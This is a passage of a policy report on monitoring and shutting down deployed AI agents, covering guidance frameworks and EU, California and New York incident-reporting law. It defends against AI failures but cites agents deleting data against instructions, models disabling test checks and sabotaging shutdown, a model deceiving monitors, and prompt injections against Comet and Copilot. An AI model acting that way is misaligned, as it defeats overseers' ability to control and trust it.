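The profile's advice on real-time detection extends Measure 3.2, in which NIST asks organisations to track risks even when current techniques can't assess them well or no metric exists for them. Speeki's *Measuring agentic AI risk*, a commercial summary, reports that the profile adds continuous real-time monitoring of agents' behaviour. The profile specifically recommends real-time failure detection for agents that have high privileges and perform high-stakes or irreversible actions.

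These conditions overlap with Partnership on AI's factors, but they may cover fewer agents. Partnership on AI treats each factor as a reason for more detection. If Speeki's summary follows the profile closely, the Berkeley advice applies only when an agent has high privileges. Suppose the shop caps each refund at $50 and therefore decides its agent has low privileges. With 100,000 runs a day and one refund per run, the agent could still pay out $5 million daily. It makes more sense to judge privileges by what the agent can do across all its runs.

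The shop also has to decide what to do about failures it can't measure, such as refunding the wrong one of two similar orders. NIST and the Berkeley profile ask organisations to document such risks. Speeki suggests listing them in a risk register, along with controls that partly compensate for them, and reviewing them as methods improve.

As one such control, clerks could check 200 random refunds. This is worth doing, but even if they found no mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, or 1,500 wrong refunds a day. The shop should record that limit too, so that nobody takes a clean sample as proof that the agent is reliable.

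The Berkeley profile gives another reason to monitor agents in use: some models cheat in tests. Speeki cites examples from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which models looked up answers on the internet, crashed servers and disabled the checks in coding tests. The profile recommends reading test transcripts for unusual ways of reaching an answer, limiting internet access and sharing the transcripts with outsiders. These measures improve the test but can't show how the agent will behave with customers six months later.

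The profile also recommends that people review an agent when it has worked unsupervised for too long, made too many calls or received a request outside its scope, according to *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a Stanford Law School critique of the profile. Software should shut the agent down if it crosses an emergency threshold, and staff should be able to shut it down by hand as a last resort.

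A limit on calls would help with the agent that looks up the same order forty times, but not with the one that refunds the wrong order, since that takes three calls like any other refund.

### Guidance in Singapore, Australia and the US

LatticeFlow AI, which sells tools for assessing AI systems, publishes a list of controls that appears to restate Singapore's national governance framework for agentic AI. The list relies heavily on preventing mistakes. An agent's permissions should last only for a set time or session and never exceed those of the person who authorised it. For riskier actions, developers should also enforce limits in the tools themselves and not rely on instructions to the model.

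The known incidents support that last recommendation. The Replit and OpenClaw agents both deleted data despite their instructions, but a limit built into the deletion tool would still have applied.

The same list requires a person's approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments, deletions and external communications. Taken literally, this would cover both the refund and the email in every run of the shop's agent. Approving the refunds alone would take the thousand or more reviewers calculated earlier, so the shop would have to limit human approval to larger refunds.

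GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has produced a separate framework. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) treat monitoring as part of an agent system's design. They want developers and operators to be able to see what agents do and why, so that they can detect anomalies in real time, debug failures later and establish who was accountable.

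Khoo and colleagues assess an agent by its capabilities, because a single tool may allow many different actions. The refund agent can make business transactions and send official communications. For each capability, the deployer considers whether the agent might fail by itself, whether someone might manipulate it, and whether a tool might malfunction.

This is a practical way to decide what to monitor. If the agent picks the wrong order by itself, the monitor has to compare the complaint with the orders. If a customer hides an instruction to refund $400 in her message, the monitor only has to compare the amount with the price. If the payment service pays twice after one call, the shop needs the service's own log. Khoo and colleagues expect significant risk to remain even after an organisation adds several controls.

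Australia's report concentrates on failures that arise between agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, sorts deployments by who can govern the agents involved:

- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. The shop's front-desk agent might pass a case to its own refund agent, and the shop can stop both.
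- Under federated governance, several organisations follow agreed rules. If the shop sells through a marketplace, it can stop its own agent but needs the marketplace or another seller to stop theirs.
- In open environments, no central authority governs the agents. A customer's personal agent might contact the shop from anywhere, and the shop may not know who runs it.

A deployer can use this classification to see the limits of its power to stop a failure. Suppose a customer's agent sends the same complaint to a shop every minute, and the shop's agent issues a refund each time. The shop can block further refunds but can't switch off the customer's agent. The Australian report identifies gaps of this kind but makes no policy recommendations.

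It also warns that some oversight methods depend on properties of current models that may not last. Astra's shorter reasoning text is an example.

On 30 April 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency published guidance on adopting AI agents. According to *Agentic AI Risk* (2026), an overview by the software vendor Openlayer, the guidance defines five categories of risk. A deployer could use them as a checklist when identifying what could go wrong.

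The table compares the main recommendations on monitoring and stopping agents.

| Guidance | What gets the most oversight | When | Who or what can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | High-stakes or irreversible actions, and agents with wide affordances | Before and during actions, and across steps | Software halts the run or alerts a person |
| Berkeley profile | Highly privileged agents with high-stakes or irreversible actions | Continuously, with extra reviews at set thresholds | Software, or staff as a last resort |
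| Controls listed by LatticeFlow AI | High-stakes and irreversible actions | Before the action | A person withholds approval, or the tool refuses the call |
| GovTech Singapore's framework | Agents with riskier capabilities | In real time and afterwards | Developers and operators get the information they need to act |
| Australian report | Interactions between agents | Continuously | Depends on who governs the agents |

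The guidance is most consistent on irreversible actions but differs more on who should decide whether they go ahead. Partnership on AI lets software stop a run without waiting for a person, which is the only practical choice when a payment becomes permanent in seconds. Human approval is safer for a rare action such as deleting a customer database, because the agent can wait and the reviewer won't see hundreds of similar requests a day.

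### Deciding in advance how to respond

An alert is more useful if staff have already agreed on how to respond. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that a risk framework for agents combine continuous monitoring with responses set in advance. The monitoring should cover the agent's actions, tool calls and changes to other systems. When the agent crosses a threshold, the deployer could contain it, reduce its privileges or roll back its changes.

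These intermediate responses matter because most alerts may be false. Let *p* be the monitor's precision, *L* the average loss that a response prevents when the alert is correct, and *c* the cost of responding to any alert. A response is worth its cost if:

$$pL > c$$

The earlier monitor has a precision of 8.7%, so if stopping a run and sending it to a clerk costs $5, doing so is worthwhile only if correct alarms prevent an average loss of more than about $58. A $40 refund on the wrong order is too small to justify it. If the shop can instead hold the payment for a second automated check that costs 50 cents, that is worthwhile for losses above about $6, assuming the check catches the mistake.

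The formula also supports monitoring agents according to risk. Srikumar and Nguyen compare the usual alternative to a hospital that uses the price of sensors to decide which patients to monitor. But *L* has to include harm to other people. If the shop's agent reveals a customer's address, the shop may lose only a few dollars, but the customer could be in danger.

### Whether to restrict agents or watch them

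Some critics argue that developers should restrict what agents can do rather than rely on catching mistakes as they happen. A restriction prevents mistakes, so there is no delay in detecting them. For example, an agent with no access to a bank account cannot make a wrong transfer from it.

Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions cover only the failures that somebody predicted. Their own two examples support this only partly, because restrictions could probably have prevented both. In one, hidden text on a webpage directed Perplexity's Comet agent to the user's banking site to extract login details. Comet could have run in a browser that wasn't logged in to the bank. In the other, which they call less predictable, an attacker emailed instructions to Microsoft 365 Copilot that could make it send out a user's sensitive files without the user clicking on anything. Copilot could have been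 blocked from sending files outside the company.

Those restrictions would also make the agents less useful. A browser agent with no access to its owner's accounts can't book her a train ticket. The shop could stop its agent from issuing wrong refunds by removing the refund tool, but clerks would then have to issue every refund.

The reply also depends on monitors catching failures nobody predicted, and there is little evidence that they do. The controlled tests mostly used known kinds of failure, and some detectors did much worse when conditions changed. A general signal, such as an unusual volume of data leaving a system, has a better chance of catching something new than a rule about one mistake, but it will also flag unusual work that is legitimate.

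A better argument for monitoring is that restrictions sometimes fail. *Parallax* (2026) describes an architecture for restricting agents that allows for such failures. Three of its principles are meant to stop harmful actions before they run. Another is to save the current state of anything the agent is about to overwrite or delete, so that someone can restore it if an ambiguous action passes those checks or an attacker gets around them.

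Saved copies work for files and databases that the system controls. *Parallax* acknowledges that they can't guarantee recovery from effects outside that control, which would include the shop's payment and email.

Recovery also depends on someone noticing the failure. Suppose the agent overwrites a customer's address on Monday and the shop notices on Friday. If the customer has changed her phone number by then, restoring the copy of her record from before the error would erase the new number. The longer the shop takes to notice the mistake, the more changes like this it has to preserve when repairing it.

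Adding restrictions also changes how well a monitor works. Suppose new restrictions prevent 90 of the 100 failures in the shop's 100,000 daily runs. The shop is much better off, but if the monitor still flags 95% of failing runs and 1% of healthy ones, it raises about 10 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones a day. Its precision falls from 8.7% to just under 1%.

The remaining failures may also be harder to recognise, because the restrictions will have removed the obvious ones. The shop should therefore adjust its monitoring after it adds a restriction. It could stop checking for actions the agent can no longer take and use the time to look for the remaining failures, such as refunds on the wrong order.

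Restrictions should generally come first, because preventing a failure is more reliable than detecting it in time. Monitoring is worthwhile for actions the agent needs to take but can get wrong.

### Whether anyone can fix an agent's scope in advance

Stanford Law School's critique calls the Berkeley profile the most comprehensive public framework for agents' risks, but finds its controls unsuited to how agents work. The profile recommends assigning each agent an autonomy level, limiting its permissions to what it needs, and setting thresholds for human review. The critique argues that this assumes someone can define an agent's scope beforehand. But agents choose tools, request new permissions and pass tasks to other agents in ways that nobody specified.

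The Berkeley profile acknowledges that an agent's scope can grow or shrink as its objectives change, so the disagreement is about whether the profile's controls can handle those changes.

The critique makes a fair point about thresholds, since if staff review the shop's agent after every ten calls, the agent could finish three refunds before the first review. The critique recommends requiring approval before specified risky actions, which the shop would need for a large refund. The shop's software can examine each of the agent's calls before carrying it out, so the critique goes too far when it argues that agents don't work in separate steps where a developer could insert a check. Inserting checks is harder when an agent hands work to another agent or clicks through a website.

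The proposed alternatives also depend on someone defining what the agent may do. They include a list of permitted actions and a dry run that compares the agent's intended actions with its permitted ones. Both check each action before the agent takes it, which is better than reviewing it afterwards. But a $40 refund on the wrong order would pass both checks, because the agent has permission to refund $40.

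The controls can still work if the scope changes. The shop could start with a short list of permitted actions and require approval for anything else. If the agent asks to use a new tool for checking parcel locations, an employee can approve it once and add it to the list. This works when requests are infrequent. If the agent needs something new in every run, staff will either spend their day approving requests or start approving them without reading them.

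The critique's strongest point is that stopping one agent doesn't stop the others it has already given work or credentials to. OpenAI had a similar problem after the Hugging Face intrusion, when its first shutdown missed a version of the model. A deployer therefore needs a list of running agents and a way to revoke the credentials they share.

The critique also mentions evidence, cited in the profile, that models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in 79 out of 100 tests. That result doesn't establish how often deployed agents would do the same, but it is a good reason to put the shutdown switch where the agent can't change it. The profile recommends safeguards against agents that try to avoid shutdown but, according to the critique, doesn't explain how to build them. The critique's author has an interest in the dispute because the essay promotes his own catalogue of 48 controls, but this objection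 doesn't depend on adopting that catalogue.

### What remains unsolved, and why

Better guidance can fix only some of these problems. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) sort problems into three classes: those where experts lack scientific or technical consensus, those where new AI practices fit badly with established risk management, and those where organisations fail to carry out what experts already agree on.

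Ziosi and colleagues apply this to planning for risks, identifying and analysing them, deciding which are acceptable, and reducing them. They leave out monitoring and review to keep the project manageable, but their classes are still useful for sorting the difficulties with real-time detection.

There is no scientific consensus on how to detect some failures, and agreement on procedure will not produce a monitor that reliably recognises a refund issued for the wrong order. Partnership on AI calls for research on recognising gradual drift from a goal and on building monitors that people can trust. It also identifies gaps in knowledge about how well human intervention works in realistic conditions.

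Other problems arise because established safety standards ask an organisation to define a product's intended use and then assess its risks. Ziosi and colleagues point out that this is difficult for general-purpose AI, because organisations also have to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. Developers are unlikely to write monitoring rules for scenarios that nobody has listed.

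Older methods are also hard to apply when responsibility extends beyond one company. A factory can inspect its own machines, but the shop can't inspect the model provider's activations or a customer's personal agent. The Australian classification helps locate this problem but doesn't give the shop access to anyone else's records.

Other failures are in implementation. At Hugging Face and OpenAI, for example, alerts didn't lead anyone to stop the agents in time. Both organisations could have responded sooner with the detection methods they already had.

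The distinction affects where to spend money. The known break-ins suggest that deployers could reduce some of the worst damage by fixing how they handle alerts. They also need better detection methods for silent failures, which raise no alert.

### The missing numbers

The recommendations described here use terms such as "continuous" and "real time" but set no numbers for detection delay, recall or false alarms. A shop that stops wrong refunds before payment and a shop that sends a daily email about them could therefore both claim to follow the guidance.

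Partnership on AI calls for standard evaluations of whether a monitor catches failures, avoids unnecessary human intervention and responds promptly. These criteria correspond closely to recall, false-alarm rate and detection delay. OpenAI has set numerical targets for speed, allowing 30 minutes for an alert and another 30 for a decision, but they apply only to its own operations.

Guidance could recommend that each deployer set a deadline for each kind of action and report what share of failures its monitor catches by then. A single deadline for all agents wouldn't make much sense, because even the shop's refund and its email have different deadlines.

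For refunds above $200, the shop might aim to catch 90% of failures before the money is sent while flagging no more than 0.1% of healthy runs. To be 95% confident that the monitor meets the 90% target, the shop would need to test it on 29 independent failures and have it catch them all. If the monitor missed one, the shop would need 46 failures in total. For the same confidence in the false-alarm target, it would need about 3,000 healthy runs with none flagged.

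The healthy runs are easy to collect. If 2% of the shop's 100,000 daily refunds are above $200, the shop has enough in two days. But if 0.1% of these fail, there are only two failures a day, so collecting 29 would take about two weeks. Staff would also have to check every large refund during that time to find the failures the monitor missed. At five minutes each, that is 167 hours of work a day.

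The shop could plant errors instead and have 29 failures by the end of the afternoon. That would be a reasonable first test, but a monitor that catches planted errors may still miss the errors the agent makes itself.

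## What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require companies to report some serious AI failures, but none sets a deadline for detecting them. The AI Act comes closest by requiring developers and deployers of certain systems to monitor them in use, but it largely lets the companies decide how quickly that monitoring must detect failures.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

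Most of the relevant duties in the AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. The Act has no separate category for agents, so an agent's classification depends on its use. An agent is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, that needs an independent safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, education, critical infrastructure and evaluating a person's creditworthiness.

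An agent that assesses loan applicants is therefore high-risk, but the shop's refund agent isn't. The refund agent's developer mainly has to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026.

A deployer can also take on a developer's duties. If a bank uses a general office agent to assess loans, the bank becomes the "provider", the Act's word for the company responsible for the system as its developer. The original developer must then tell the bank about known ways the agent fails, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn the agent into a high-risk system.

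### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main ones to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Council of the EU (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

The start date for incident reports is harder to work out. The amending law, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Developers' duties to monitor systems after release (Article 72) and report serious incidents (Article 73) are in Chapter IX, so under the text of the law they have applied since August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats both duties as already binding for AI in some regulated products.

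But Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is in the postponed part. The Act also exempts systems that were on the market before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Article 73 therefore seems unlikely to bind any lending agent in October 2026. The reporting duty for these agents probably starts in practice in December 2027, though a court might read the law differently.

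The exemption could last for years. The Council of the EU explains that the date of the first unit of a given type and model counts for all later units. A private bank could therefore install a lending agent in 2029 and have none of these duties, if the developer sold the first copy in 2027 and has not significantly changed the design since. Many agents will lose the exemption sooner if replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

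### What companies have to record and monitor

The 2026 amendments left the core duties on logs, oversight and deployers' monitoring unchanged.

| Article | Who | Main duty | Does someone have to detect a failure as it happens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it automatically records relevant events | No |
| 14 | Developer | Design it so that people can oversee it in use, notice anomalies and stop it | No, but it has to be possible |
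| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs | Only if the instructions for use call for it |
| 72 | Developer | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | No set time |
| 73 | Developer | Report serious incidents | No, the report comes afterwards |

Article 14 is the part of the EU AI Act that comes closest to requiring real-time failure detection. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, detect unexpected behaviour, override its output and stop it safely. But this is a rule about design, so a developer could comply by providing a good display, even if nobody watches it.

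Article 26 is meant to put someone in front of that display. The deployer has to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep automatic logs under its control for at least six months. It also has to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which gives the developer a lot of influence over how closely the deployer looks. If the instructions call for a daily check of refusal rates, the bank should do one. If they only recommend regular review, it is much less clear what the bank has to do. (A bank can also meet this monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law.)

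A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities without undue delay. The duty to suspend use goes further than most incident-reporting rules, but it applies only once the deployer has reason to think there is such a risk.

### When the reporting clocks start

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which the Act defines by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The developer must report an incident immediately after establishing that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The European Commission's *Article 73* also sets final deadlines, which run from when the developer or, where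 applicable, the deployer "becomes aware" of the incident, and it doesn't add "or should have become aware".

The table compares these limits with those in other laws.

| Law | What triggers a report | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident | Awareness | 15 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death | Awareness | 10 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Critical infrastructure, or an infringement across several countries | Awareness | 2 days |
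| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited vulnerability or severe security incident in a digital product | Awareness | 24 hours for a first warning |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Determination that it occurred | 72 hours |

The cyber rule has applied since 11 September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act itself doesn't specify a number of days.

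SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They report to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
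- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

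A model that deceives its developer can therefore trigger a report before anyone is hurt. It is arguable whether the agents' intrusion at Hugging Face met that definition. If it did, the 15 days would have started when OpenAI discovered what its agents had done, not when they broke in.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and after amendments its triggers largely follow California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office described the deadline as 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Under the bill that legislators passed in June, the period also began when the developer learned enough to reasonably believe there had been an incident. If the deadline runs only from the developer's determination, a security team could spend a week deciding whether an ambiguous alert shows that a model deceived its monitors before the 72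 hours begin.

Neither state law covers ordinary agent failures. A refund on the wrong order or a wrongly refused loan falls far below both thresholds.

### Whether a company can avoid reporting by not looking

All the fixed deadlines in the table depend on what a company knows. If a developer takes *D* days to notice a serious incident, its report under the 15-day limit is due *D* + 15 days after the incident began. Slow monitoring therefore delays the deadline, and the developer won't report an incident it never detects.

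Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires developers to do more than report failures. They must also collect and analyse data on their systems "actively and systematically". A developer that collects nothing breaks this rule even if its system never fails, and an authority that learns of a failure from someone else can ask to see the monitoring plan. SB 53 has a weaker requirement, under which developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

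So the law requires these companies to look for failures, but it doesn't require them to do so quickly. Article 72 doesn't set how often a developer has to analyse its data, and a monthly analysis could plausibly count as systematic. The original Act required the European Commission to set a binding template for monitoring plans. The amended version replaces the template with guidance, due by 2 September 2027, because the Council of the EU wanted to let developers tailor monitoring to their organisations.

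There is a good case for keeping the detection time flexible. A safety component in a lift may have to detect a fault in a fraction of a second, whereas bias in an exam-marking system may become visible only after hundreds of papers, so no single limit would suit both. A fixed limit could also discourage honest reports, since a company that found a three-week-old failure could not report it without admitting that it had broken the limit.

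However, this argument applies only to setting one numerical limit for every system. The Act already sets reporting limits of 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the kind of incident. Legislators could also require developers to include a detection deadline for each kind of failure in their monitoring plans, and voluntary guidance could recommend that deployers do the same. An authority could then compare the plans with the logs.

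### A lending agent that fails for three weeks

Suppose a software company puts a new lending agent on the market in January 2028, after the main duties for Annex III systems have started. A bank in one EU country uses it to decide on loans. On 6 March an update makes the agent treat addresses in certain districts as a sign of unpaid debts. Most people in those districts belong to an ethnic minority. The agent wrongly refuses 40 applicants a day, and each receives a normal-looking letter. On 27 March, after 840 wrong refusals, a bank employee looking into complaints finds the pattern.

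| Date in 2028 | Who | What they owe |
|---|---|---|
| Before 6 March | Developer | Automatic logs, a design that people can oversee, and a working monitoring system |
| Before 6 March | Bank | Competent overseers, and storage of the logs |
| 6 to 26 March | Both | Continued monitoring, with no set time for finding the failure |
| 27 March | Bank | Suspend the agent and immediately inform the developer, then the authority |
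| By 11 April | Developer | Report the serious incident to the national authority |
| Within 7 days of the report | Authority | Take appropriate measures |

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours for the bank. If the developer doesn't answer within 24 hours, the bank has to make the report itself. The 11 April deadline is counted from the bank's discovery. If the period instead starts when the developer hears from the bank a day later, the deadline is 12 April. Either way, a report made more than five weeks after the first wrong refusal could be on time, although the developer should report earlier if it establishes the cause earlier.

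The developer has to preserve the evidence, even though it will want to fix the agent quickly. Under Article 73, it must tell the authority before its investigation alters the agent in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. The draft guidance lists changes to log files among the alterations to consider. Suspending the agent and keeping a copy of the faulty version would be safer than overwriting it immediately.

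Whether either company broke the law before 27 March depends on what its monitoring should have included. The failure was easy to detect from daily refusal rates. If the affected districts normally send 100 applications a day and the agent normally refuses 30 of them, the update raised refusals to 70 a day. The standard error of the daily refusal rate is about 4.6 percentage points, so a rise of 40 points would have stood out after one day. If the developer's instructions called for a daily comparison by district and the bank skipped it, the bank probably failed to monitor properly, unless it can rely on its compliance with financial law.

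If nobody had planned such a comparison, an authority could argue that the developer's monitoring was inadequate, because discrimination is a well-known risk in lending. That argument seems strong, but the authority couldn't point to a date by which the Act required the developer to notice the discrimination. The bank could also have compared refusals by ethnicity. The amended Act allows deployers, under strict conditions, to use such sensitive data to detect bias, but doesn't require them to.

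Whether the refusals must be reported also depends on their cause. Suppose the update had instead made the agent misread a new payslip format, and it had wrongly refused the same number of people, but across all groups. The European Commission's draft lists a wrongly denied loan as indirect harm. But it would make infringements of fundamental rights reportable only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale, and its lending examples involve discrimination. The payslip error probably wouldn't qualify. The bank and the developer would still have to deal with the fault, but 840 people could lose loans without anyone having to send the authority a serious-incident report. The Commission proposes a high threshold because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action.

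If the same failure had happened in October 2026, the companies probably wouldn't have had to report even the discriminatory refusals under Article 73, although laws against discrimination would still have applied.

Applicants can start the process earlier by complaining. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a complaints tool run by the AI Office, which can forward a case to a national authority. But an applicant sees only her own refusal. Even if she knows that she has no unpaid debts, she can't see that the agent has refused 39 other people that day for the same reason.
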